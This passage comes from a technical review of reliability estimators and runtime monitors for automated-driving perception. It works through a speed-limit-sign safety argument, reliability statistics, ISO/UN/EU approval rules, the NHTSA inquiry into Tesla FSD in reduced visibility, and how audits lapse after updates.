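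The permitted rates in the last column may also be too high. They include credit for the monitor catching misses hidden by wrong labels, but the 200 misses used to test the monitor could not have included any of these. Without that credit, the permitted rate in the third row falls from 0.11% to about 0.07%.

Kläs and colleagues supplement the numerical argument with a separate one that the developer has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The second argument matters when the numerical target is easy to meet, because a developer could otherwise meet the target and leave known faults unfixed.

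### Weighting errors by how often they matter

The calculation by Kläs and colleagues uses one miss rate for all conditions. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the possible inputs into many small cells. The probability of misclassifying a random input is then

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls into cell i, and λᵢ is the classifier's error rate there. This is the same weighted average as the earlier one over dry weather and rain, only with much smaller groups.

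The method has four steps:

1. Make the cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate each cell's weight from data collected in use.
3. Draw random inputs within each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
4. Combine the results, carrying along the uncertainty of each estimate.

Dong and colleagues tried this on three artificial datasets of points in a square.

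| Dataset | Error rate on test data | Estimated λ | Upper bound at 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

The estimate is below the ordinary test error every time, and almost ten times lower for the sparse data. If the test points represent actual use, the test error is also an estimate of λ, so the two should roughly agree.

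A likely cause is how the method treats empty cells, which contain no labelled point. It assumes that the classifier's most frequent answer in such a cell is correct, so a cell the classifier consistently gets wrong counts as almost perfect. This would explain why the gap is largest for the sparse data, which should leave the most cells empty. Ma and Zhao's rule against using predictions as evidence applies here too.

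The upper bounds also look too tight. They match the published variances only if those figures are actually standard deviations. If the figures are variances, as labelled, the bound for the main example should be about 0.88%.

Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions, including that the data represent the operational profile, that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, and that the estimates for different cells are independent. They warn that developers often balance training data across classes, which violates the first assumption. Photographs have far too many cells to test them all, so the method compresses the images to estimate the weights and then tests only a sample of cells.

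In the sign example, a cell would contain one photograph and all images that differ from it by tiny pixel changes. Rain changes an image much more, so the rainy image belongs to another cell. A classifier that withstands tiny pixel changes in dry weather may still fail in rain, so the sample has to include rainy cells with the right weights.

Tests of whole vehicles need the same weighting. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of failure for a scenario drawn at random from actual use. Suppose a car fails 20% of scenarios in fog at dusk and 0.1% of all others. If half of the scenarios in a test suite are in fog at dusk, the car will fail about 10% of the suite. If fog at dusk makes up 1% of driving, the car will fail about 0.3% of scenarios on the road. A suite without any fog at dusk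 would give a failure rate of only 0.1%.

Zhao and colleagues therefore object to treating test coverage, the share of listed conditions tested, as a measure of the remaining risk. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults would hardly improve reliability.

### What one failure does to the claim

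Once cars are on the road, their logs can support or undermine the safety claim. Salako and Muhammad analyse logs with conservative Bayesian inference, which lets an assessor state only part of a prior belief, such as 90% confidence before any driving that a monitor meets its design target. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the safety claim.

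Suppose the target is at most one wrong decision in 10,000, and the safety case claims at most one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The odds in favour of the monitor must rise from 9:1 to 19:1, so the data must be 19/9 (about 2.1) times as likely for a good monitor as for a bad one. About 830 decisions without a failure are enough, by Salako and Muhammad's formula.

Suppose the monitor has made one mistake, accepting a dangerous reading. If the log records the mistake only as a "failure", the assessor needs about 7,000 correct decisions in total to reach 95% confidence, assuming that neither false alarms nor missed dangers can be rarer than one in a million. If the log records it as a missed danger, the assessor needs about 8,500. If the assessor has to allow that a good monitor might never miss a danger, no number of correct decisions is enough.

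Although the method is meant to be conservative, it leads to a more optimistic conclusion when the log doesn't show the type of failure. A sceptic who knows that the failure was a missed danger can argue that a good monitor's rare failures would nearly all be false alarms, so this monitor probably isn't good. Without knowing the type, the sceptic can't make that argument.

The difference is modest in this example because the claim is ten times weaker than the target. In Salako and Muhammad's own example, the target is about one failure in 9 billion decisions, and the claims come close to it. The type makes no difference before the first failure, but if one failure follows a long run without any, the assessor needs about a thousand times as much further evidence if the log gives the type as if it doesn't.

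An assessor whose log doesn't record the type of each failure can still be cautious. If there were two failures, the assessor calculates the confidence for two false alarms, for two missed dangers and for one of each, and uses the lowest result.

The analysis assumes that decisions are independent, that the software and conditions of use stay the same, and that all labels are correct. Salako and Muhammad test the first assumption with a model in which each outcome can depend on the previous one. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, confidence rises at first as decisions without a failure accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failures could mean that the car has met only easy conditions, which would make the run weak evidence about harder ones.

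Salako and Muhammad don't convert failures per decision into crashes per hour. Their result could supply the error rate in an ISCaP argument, but the developer would still need evidence for the exposure and the crash probability.

### A safety argument for the speed limit sign

We can now make a small but complete argument about harm for the sign example. All its numbers are invented. The top claim is that wrong speed limit readings cause at most one crash per 250,000 hours of driving within the ODD.

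A defeater is a fact that would make a claim false or its evidence worthless. The table lists one or two for each claim.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: the car enters at most two 30 zones an hour, at most 10% of them in rain | Maps and weather records | The operator moves the cars to a wetter town |
| Pattern: it enters a zone too fast only if the monitor accepts a reading above 30 | Analysis of the software, simulation | The camera never detects the sign, so there is no reading to reject |
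| Calibration: the monitor accepts final readings only if R scores them at least 0.9999 in dry weather or 0.999 in rain, and they are right at least that often | 37,000 accepted readings in dry weather and 3,700 in rain, each of a different sign, none wrong | The labels come from an outdated map; the manufacturer changes the camera |
| Coverage: the tests include every condition that affects C | At least 200 signs for each combination of weather, light and sign size | Stickers cause errors, but nobody listed them |
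| Fidelity: the tree S makes the same decision as R on at least 99% of signs in each condition | Both models run on the same new images | S and R disagree in fog at dusk; the developer picked S from many trees |
| Harm: at most 1 in 100 entries at excessive speed ends in a crash | Simulation with deliberate misreadings | Some of the zones are outside schools |

The crash rate follows from four of these claims:

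2 × (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001) × 0.01 = 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is one crash in about 263,000 hours, so the top claim holds by a small margin. In the town where four signs in ten appear in rain, the rate would be one in 109,000 hours, and the claim would fail. It would also fail if a single reading among the 3,700 in rain were wrong, because the error bound would rise from 0.10% to 0.15% and the crash rate to one in about 208,000 hours. The sample sizes give 97.5% confidence for each kind of weather, and so at least 95% for both together.

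The safety claim depends on R's calibration only among the readings the monitor accepts, so a low average calibration error over all of R's scores would not support it.

The crash rate calculation does not use the fidelity claim, so its result would still be valid even if S were a poor copy of R. The review would be less reliable, however, because an engineer might use the tree to decide which conditions affect R and therefore which combinations need testing. If S is unfaithful, the list of conditions behind the coverage claim may be incomplete.

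If the auditor tests 200 signs from one combination of conditions, such as small signs at dusk, and finds no errors, they can exclude only error rates above about 1.5% for that combination. This is enough coverage to find a gross weakness, but not to show that every combination meets the 0.1% limit for rain. The safety case should therefore state that the limit applies to rain as a whole.

### When the readable model is also the monitor

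If the developer removes R and uses the tree to decide which readings the car accepts, the fidelity claim is no longer part of the argument, and the calibration evidence has to come from the tree's own scores.

Instead of the claim about fidelity, the safety case must show that the software in the car matches the tree in the case, and that the tree receives the same kind of information on the road as in the tests, for example from the same rain sensor.

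When the tree is used as a monitor rather than a surrogate, changing it also changes how the car behaves. Pruning it no longer just makes a document easier to read; it alters which signs the car obeys, so the developer has to repeat the labelled tests. However, incidents become easier to investigate, because the log can record the leaf behind every decision and an investigator can trace a misread sign to the test images that justified accepting it.

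Developers can easily count the benefit of such a monitor twice. In the earlier example, C misreads 29 of 1,000 signs, and a monitor that rejects every reading in rain catches 20 of them, or 69%. Of the 900 readings it accepts, 1% are wrong. Someone who uses this 1% as the test error rate and then reduces it by 69% for the monitor gets 0.3%, but the 1% already includes the monitor's effect. In the formula by Kläs and colleagues, p must be the error rate before the monitor rejects anything.

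*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* uses the same fuzzy rules to determine the ODD, define the groups for the safety case and monitor the detector. If the rules wrongly rate the detector as reliable in snow, the ODD permits snow and the monitor accepts the detections there. The monitor is therefore a poor safeguard against mistakes in the ODD. A developer can avoid this by setting the ODD from separate data, or by adding a check that works differently, such as comparing the camera with the laser scanner.

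## What standards and vehicle approval ask for

Standards describe how engineers should develop and check a vehicle, and approval law sets the conditions for selling it. A standard binds a manufacturer only when a law or contract refers to it. Most of these texts cover whole vehicles or components in general, so a developer has to work out which provisions apply to a reliability estimator.

### Five standards

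The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote four of the five main documents, and UL, an American standards organisation, wrote the fifth. ISO sells the full texts of its four and publishes a free summary of each.

| Document | Edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, December 2018 | Hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 21448 | First, June 2022 | Hazards from functions that work as designed but are not good enough, and from foreseeable misuse |
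| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, April 2025 | Design, verification and validation of automated driving systems |
| UL 4600 | Third, March 2023 | Safety cases for autonomous vehicles |

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a programming error that makes R output the previous image's score. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when R works exactly as designed, for example if it gives small signs in rain a score of 0.95 when C reads only 80% of them correctly. Developers who follow ISO 21448 look for functional insufficiencies (here R's overconfidence) and the triggering conditions that expose them (here rain).

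ISO/PAS 8800 covers undesired behaviour of AI components caused by the limits of a model, mistakes in development or random hardware faults. The classifier C and a neural reliability estimator R would both count as AI components. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance for whole automated driving systems.

ISO 26262 contains requirements, marked by the word "shall", and tables of methods rated as highly recommended, recommended or neither, depending on how dangerous a failure would be. For functions whose failure would be most dangerous, it requires an independent safety assessment. The assessor may work for the manufacturer, as long as the responsible department does not control the assessor's management, resources or decisions. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment. It sets no performance thresholds, so the developer has to choose a calibration standard for R and defend that choice in the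 safety case.

The public ISO summaries contain no calibration measure for confidence scores, no minimum performance for a runtime monitor and no rule on how to explain a score. A developer who claims that ISO/PAS 8800 requires a particular test for R should be able to name the clause.

### Analysis tool or safety mechanism

The evidence required for the tree S depends on where S runs. On an engineer's computer, S is an analysis tool, and its errors do harm only if someone acts on them and no other check catches them. In the car, S is a safety mechanism, and its errors directly affect which signs the car obeys.

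Part 8 of ISO 26262 has a procedure for deciding how much evidence a software tool needs. The developer first asks whether an error in the tool could introduce a fault into the product or leave one undetected. If not, the tool needs no qualification, meaning special evidence that it works. Otherwise, the developer rates the likelihood that other checks would catch the error as high, medium or low. The tool needs qualification only if the rating is medium or low. The developer can then qualify it, for example, by validating it or by evaluating how its makers developed it.

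In the earlier example, the tree S gives small signs in rain 0.80 while R gives them 0.95. An engineer who relies on S may see no need to test these signs, which leaves the fault in R hidden. If the test plan includes 200 labelled images from every condition regardless of S's output, about 40 of the 200 small signs in rain will be accepted but wrong. The tests will then expose the fault, so S probably needs no qualification. But if the engineer uses S to choose which conditions to test, no other check is likely to find the fault. S then needs validation, most naturally by measuring its fidelity to R in each condition. This is an interpretation of rules that engineers normally apply to compilers and test software.

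When S replaces R as the monitor in the car, the developer has to show how many of C's dangerous errors S lets through, how S behaves when its own inputs fail, and whether it reacts in time. The timing requirement doesn't apply to a tree used offline. Suppose the car is driving at 50 km/h and C first reads a 30 sign from 40 metres away. Gentle braking to 30 km/h takes about 25 metres, which leaves 15 metres, or 1.1 seconds, for C to read the sign, S to reject a wrong reading and the fallback to start braking.

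ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily people can control it. A monitor normally gets the grade of the safety goal it protects, and grades closer to D require stricter development and testing.

### A proposed monitor

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) propose a way to fit monitors into these standards. They derive safety rules from the hazards that ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 cover, write the rules in a mathematical notation for signals that change over time, and generate the monitor's software from them. When the system breaks a rule, the monitor reports which rule it was, by how much the system broke it, and which signals were responsible, so the intervention can be explained without explaining the neural network.

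The test ran a pedestrian detector through 100 ordinary and 100 difficult scenarios in a driving simulator. The detector had to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. It failed in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures, or 93.5%. With so few failures, the true share could be anywhere between 79% and 99%. In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue.

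The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenarios. Yang and Wang correctly note that this is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%. They do not report how many false alarms it raised in the 69 difficult scenarios that the detector passed, where rain and glare would make them more likely.

The 93.5% figure is also partly circular, because Yang and Wang counted failures by the same rule that the monitor enforces. It shows that the monitor applies the rule fairly well, but not that breaking the rule predicts a crash.

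The threshold of 0.8 makes this particular rule depend on the detector's calibration, although Yang and Wang present the method as independent of it. If the detector gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.75, doubling its raw scores would raise the confidence to 0.90 without changing its answer, and the monitor would no longer count that frame against the detector.

Yang and Wang propose what they call a certifiable pathway, but a manufacturer that follows it still has to demonstrate conformity with each standard separately.

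### Approval in the EU

The EU uses type approval, in which a national authority examines a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. Regulation 2022/1426 is binding law in every member state, and the European Commission's current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The original text covers fully automated vehicles in three uses: transport within a predefined area, transport between fixed points on a predefined route, and automated parking.

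*Tests and Audit Requirements*, by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, lists the original regulation's twelve groups of performance requirements, including driving in normal and critical traffic, behaviour at the boundaries of the ODD, responses to failures, and cyber security. The paper points out that none of the requirements refers to an AI component. A manufacturer can use R to argue that the car behaves properly at the boundaries of its ODD, but the requirements contain no specific criterion the authority could use to assess R's calibration.

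KBA's *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function* describes how Germany's motor transport authority handles small-series approvals. The authority also looks at the manufacturer, which needs a certificate of compliance for its safety management system before it can apply. This system is the set of processes by which the manufacturer controls safety throughout a vehicle's life.

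Guidance helps national authorities apply the regulation in the same way. CCAM's *Interpretation of EU Regulation on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems* describes a first interpretation report, which a group of experts helped write and the Commission published. A second addendum, by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025), covers the ODD and the tests that the approval authority carries out.

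Régnier and colleagues' audit protocol covers AI in more depth than the regulation does. It is one of the few published for AI in automated vehicles, and comes from PRISSMA, a French research project that ran from 2021 to 2024. It treats calibration, uncertainty and unfamiliar data as parts of robustness, and also covers explainability. The assessment must state which AI subsystems it covers and how it divides the checks between audit, simulation, track and open road, and must justify any requirement it leaves out. In the sign example, an assessor could list R separately from C, because R can fail while C works normally. The protocol's requirements are recommendations and have no legal force of their own.

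### The United Nations rules

The UN forum adopted two related texts on 24 June 2026, and Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains how they differ. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Countries that apply the regulation issue type approvals and recognise each other's. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the US, Canada and China. It is a common technical standard, and each of these three countries decides whether to turn it into national law.

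Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. According to the depositary notice of 30 July 2026 from the United Nations (2026), its members have six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than one-fifth of them do. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027, which fits the start date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Even then, vehicles will still need approval from national authorities, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

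Under the new rules, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer needs a safety case and an audited safety management system. Mondaq also lists a ban on self-modifying AI, which would probably rule out a reliability estimator that keeps learning from its errors once it is in the car.

Mutual recognition leaves the examination to one authority. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces minutes in which Switzerland asked whether the draft's rules on the competence of approval authorities also applied to authorities that accept another country's approval. The UK representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval. If that authority lacks the expertise to question R's scores, the authorities that recognise its approval may also miss problems with them.

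Two planned documents may give more detailed advice, and either could cover confidence scores. The first is a later version of draft guidance from May 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes as covering the safety case without adding new obligations. The later version is meant to include guidance on evidence, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists it for a working party's session in September. The second is a reference document on AI that a separate UN group plans to submit in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

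### The UK and the US

The UK is a member of the 1958 agreement, so Regulation No. 185 will apply there unless the government opts out. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, expects the UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads. Under the UK's own Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without human monitoring, and a company takes responsibility for how it drives. As of June 2025, the government planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

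In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards. No federal authority has to approve a safety case before a vehicle goes on sale, though states can set further conditions for driverless operation.

A current dispute shows how little this certification covers perception. Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but Tesla certified that it meets every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the data behind that certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026), and then demanded sworn answers by 30 September, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026). The standards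 in dispute concern physical features such as a foot-operated brake and mirrors, so a car could meet all of them with a badly calibrated R.

| Place | Who examines the safety argument before sale | What is binding in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | National approval authority | Regulation 2022/1426 |
| Countries applying UN Regulation No. 185 | Authority that grants the approval | Existing national or EU law; the UN regulation is not yet in force |
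| UK | Approval authority, once the UN regulation applies | National law; the 2024 Act is not yet fully in effect |
| US | No federal authority | Federal safety standards, which manufacturers certify themselves |

### Tesla in fog, glare and dust

Although the US does not approve vehicles before sale, a US investigation has produced the most detailed official questions about a reliability signal in this field. The investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver assistance system that a driver must supervise. In countries with type approval, a separate text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers such systems.

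When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it developed a degradation detection system that warns the driver when the cameras' view is too poor. This system is a reliability estimator that assesses viewing conditions instead of individual classifier outputs.

NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage on 18 March 2026, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its vision, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also found other crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The estimator therefore failed at about the same time as the perception it was supposed to check.

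Tesla started developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so NHTSA believes there may have been more.

The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the next stage of a defect investigation. According to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*, it now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, contains 24 numbered requests. For two versions of the detector, Tesla has to provide:

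- the sizes of the training, validation and test datasets, and how many examples in each show conditions such as fog, glare or airborne dust;
- the numbers of true and false positives and negatives;
- the classification threshold, and the reasons for any change to it;
- ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers the detector.

The four counts would let NHTSA calculate how often the detector misses poor visibility and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose a test has 9,900 clear clips and 100 with poor visibility, of which 90 show fog or glare and 10 show dust. The detector flags 85 of the 90, none of the 10 and 99 of the clear clips. It therefore catches 85% of the poor-visibility clips, but 54% of its alerts are false. Counts pooled across conditions would not show that it misses every dust clip, and the letter does not explicitly request separate counts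 for each condition.

The result also depends on what the labels mean. If a true positive is a clip that someone labelled as foggy, the counts measure how well the detector recognises fog, not how well it predicts that FSD will fail to detect a car. Measuring that prediction requires comparing the detector's output with FSD's real errors. The detector should flag a low sun that hides a truck but not a light fog that does no harm, even if both are easy to recognise.

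A detector that recognises fog half a second before impact still counts as correct, but a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 42 metres at 100 km/h before starting to brake. The letter therefore also requests the time from when an obstruction comes into view to when the system recognises it, and the time from first detection to any alert.

Other requests cover how the detector's output leads to driver alerts. Tesla has to state the confidence threshold for each alert and whether drivers can dismiss it. It also has to explain a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. The study of lane-keeping displays could not establish whether the cars had failed to detect a problem or had detected it without showing a warning. With both the detector's counts and the alert rules, NHTSA should be able to distinguish the two.

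The agency also wants details of changes intended to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking, including any loss in detection, because raising a threshold to reduce false alarms usually causes more missed detections.

Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026. No recall or closing decision appears to have followed by early October, and the investigation has not established that the system has a safety defect.

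### Where surrogate fidelity could fit

None of the requirements described above lists surrogate fidelity as evidence. NHTSA's letter does not mention it, and neither do the public summaries of the ISO standards or the published descriptions of the UN rules. The EU's original performance requirements do not mention AI components at all. The full standards may include details that the summaries omit, so a developer who wants to offer S as evidence should check their clauses on software tools.

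The closest approval requirement concerns simulation. The EU regulation includes a framework for assessing the credibility of models used in virtual tests, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists a similar framework in the UN draft. The same reasoning applies to S, because S stands in for R as a simulated road stands in for a real one. In both cases, the developer should show how closely the substitute matches the original under the conditions where people rely on it. But applying the framework to S extends it beyond simulation, and an approval authority may not accept that.

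Fidelity could also matter when a regulator asks how an estimator works. NHTSA's letter requires a detailed description of the logic or algorithms that detect poor visibility. A manufacturer that answered with a readable surrogate would be describing S rather than the detector in the car. An incomplete or inaccurate answer can lead to civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, so the manufacturer should label the tree as an approximation and report its fidelity separately for fog, glare and dust.

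## Keeping the audit valid after updates and in changing conditions

An audit result holds for one version of C, R and S, with one type of camera and a known set of conditions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a claim about a deployed system can lapse without an obvious failure, for example after retraining, sensor replacement, software updates or a widening of the operating domain.

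### What lapses after a change

| Change | R against real errors | S against R | S against real errors | Data the developer can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C retrained | Lapses | Lapses if R uses C's outputs or internal values | Lapses | Labelled images not used in retraining |
| R recalibrated | Lapses | Lapses | Still valid | The record of C's right and wrong readings, except those used to recalibrate R |
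| Camera replaced | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses | The known position and meaning of each sign |
| Snow added to the ODD | Valid without snow | Valid without snow | Valid without snow | All data for the old conditions |

The comparison of R with the real errors is the most fragile part of the audit, because it depends on C, R and the images. After retraining, the old labels are still correct, but the developer has to run C and R on the images again and recount, separately for each condition. Suppose one sign in ten is seen in rain, and retraining reduces C's error rate in dry weather from 1% to 0.3% but raises it in rain from 20% to 22%. The overall rate falls from 2.9% to about 2.5%, so the update looks like an improvement. The stored images must also include those whose readings the old monitor rejected, because the new version may accept some of them.

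Comparing S with R again after an update takes little work, but it is easy to forget. In the first example, R gave small signs in rain 0.95, S gave them 0.93, and C read 80% of them correctly. If the developer recalibrates R to 0.80, R matches C's accuracy, but the gap between S and R grows from 0.02 to 0.13, so the tree is no longer a good copy of R.

The gap between S and the real errors stays at 0.13 because neither S nor C has changed. That result is still valid, but it no longer helps anyone understand the monitor in the car.

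A new camera invalidates all three comparisons because every stored image comes from the old camera. The developer can drive the same routes again and take the labels from a map if nobody has replaced the signs. Mounting both cameras on one car shows directly which signs C now reads differently.

If the developer adds snow to the operating conditions, the old results still hold for the old conditions, but the overall figures need new weights. The old tree will also score snow images, but those scores are unsupported until the developer tests them.

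*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) mentions a method that marks each part of a safety case as "reuse", "recheck" or "revise" after a change. If the developer recalibrates R in the speed limit sign argument, the method would mark the exposure and harm claims "reuse", the calibration claim "recheck", and the tree "revise". However, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), some updates need only a local check while others invalidate several later claims, and researchers have yet to develop principled rules for telling them apart.

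### Updating confidence while the car drives

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold, used to test a claim in the safety case during operation. UL 4600 introduced the term for autonomous vehicles. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as accidents, while leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence readings, give earlier warning.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that most runtime monitors report only whether something crossed a limit. Their method uses these reports to update confidence in a claim. Their example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In design-time tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. In subjective logic, which CUBICS also uses, these counts give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty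 of 0.0008. The researchers then added some uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the test data.

During the drive, the indicator compares the number of missed cones in each frame with the number present within a set distance. A frame is a violation if the detector misses at least half of them. Ten frames form a window, and the update after each window has two steps:

1. Add the window's good frames and violations to the evidence for and against the claim.
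2. Move part of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the indicator's own disbelief, which is the number of violations divided by 12.

The table starts from the design-time counts without the added uncertainty, and assumes that the share moved in step 2 equals the indicator's disbelief.

| Violations in ten frames | Belief after step 1 | Belief after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
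| 1 | 0.956 | 0.876 |
| 5 | 0.954 | 0.556 |

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose this imbalance so that a violation would have an immediate effect. Recovering from a single violation would take about 4,400 good frames. But each violation still removes about 8% of the belief, while the gain from each good window shrinks as evidence accumulates. If violations continue at a steady rate, however low, belief eventually falls towards zero, even if the detector still finds 95.66% of cones. The belief value can serve as an alarm, but it is unsuitable as a probability in a crash rate calculation.

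Confidence can also rise without good reason, because a frame without cones counts as a good frame. At ten frames a second, an hour on an empty motorway adds 36,000 good frames and raises belief from 0.956 to 0.997, although the detector has not had to find any cones. The threshold is also far weaker than the claim. A detector that misses two of five cones in every frame has a recall of 60% but never triggers a violation, so confidence in the claimed 95.66% keeps growing. Counting only frames with cones and setting the threshold closer to the claimed recall would fix both problems.

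The researchers tested the rule in the CARLA driving simulator. In one scene, the detector missed several cones, probably because they hid one another, and belief in the claim fell and then recovered slowly. In other scenarios, belief rose during a drive without violations, and uncertainty remained after a short drive at night. The rule therefore behaves as its designers intended, but the researchers did not test whether a fall in confidence predicts later failures.

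The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone. A real car doesn't have these positions, so it can't calculate this indicator. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest increasing the uncertainty over time when no new evidence arrives, which would make an old audit result expire gradually.

### Confidence from weather and speed

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) calculate confidence from the driving conditions using a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. Their example is an automated valet parking system that must detect pedestrians.

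The developer starts with a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an object, and traces the events that could lead to it in a fault tree. Each event becomes a variable in the network. So do the conditions behind the events, such as fog, lighting and speed, which are given defined ranges (heavy rain, for example, starts at 0.77 cm an hour). Experts fill in the first probability tables, and simulation data can refine them later. Other parts of the network cover how well the dataset represents relevant scenarios, how much the detector's outputs vary under Monte Carlo dropout, and how adequate the tests were.

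While driving, the car enters the current conditions into the network, which calculates the confidence. Suppose the experts put the probability of a correct detection at 0.98 in clear weather and 0.80 in heavy rain, and the car is 90% sure that it is raining heavily. The confidence is then 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.98, or about 0.82. It would still be 0.82 if the detector succeeded only 60% of the time in heavy rain, because missed pedestrians do not affect the confidence unless someone uses them to update the tables.

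The case study ran in CARLA, where a script changed the weather and the network calculated a confidence value from the weather, road type and speed. This shows that the calculation can run as part of a simulated vehicle. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do not compare the confidence value with the detector's actual errors, so the value's calibration and ability to rank are unknown. An auditor would have to test it like any other R.

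An auditor can also check part of the study without any data, because the paper prints some of the rules that a decision tree learned from simulation runs to define the limits of the ODD. For the same lighting, fog and sun angle, one rule puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, and another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h back inside it if there is little rain. In heavier rain, two other rules allow fog values up to 2,615 and exclude higher ones. The paper measures fog as visibility in metres, so these rules would exclude the clearer weather. Either the printed rules contain mistakes or the tree has learned accidental patterns in the simulation data.

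### Checking without labels

Nobody labels every frame a vehicle records on the road, so developers have to look for errors in other ways, each of which misses certain kinds.

| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Later detections of the same object | Brief misses, flickering | Objects never detected, the same wrong reading in every frame |
| Other sensors | Missing or misplaced objects | Hidden objects, a 30 sign read as 80 |
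| Other models | Errors of one model | Errors that all the models share |
| Human review | Errors that all the machines share | Errors outside the sample, signs illegible even to a person |

*Failing to Learn* (2017) uses a tracker to find missed detections. If the tracker predicts a car in a frame where the detector reports none, the detector may have missed it. But the tracker can't predict a car that the detector has never found. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) added position errors to simulated objects to test two kinds of checks: checks over time and checks against another sensor. In one test, the checks over time found more than 95% of brief errors larger than 0.4 metres, but they did worse on longer ones. At an intersection, the sensor checks found only about 90%, because some objects were hidden from the sensor.

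For disagreement between models, *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measured how often several detectors are wrong about the same object. The study used images from CARLA and counted missed objects and false detections as errors. The table is calculated from its results for YOLOv8n, a small object detector, alone and in combination.

| Detectors compared | All wrong | Some right, some wrong |
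|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 19.4% | – |
| With YOLOv11n, a similar model | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| With FCOS, a different design | 7.8% | 19.3% |
| YOLOv8n on five camera positions | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| Five different detectors | 4.4% | 32.8% |

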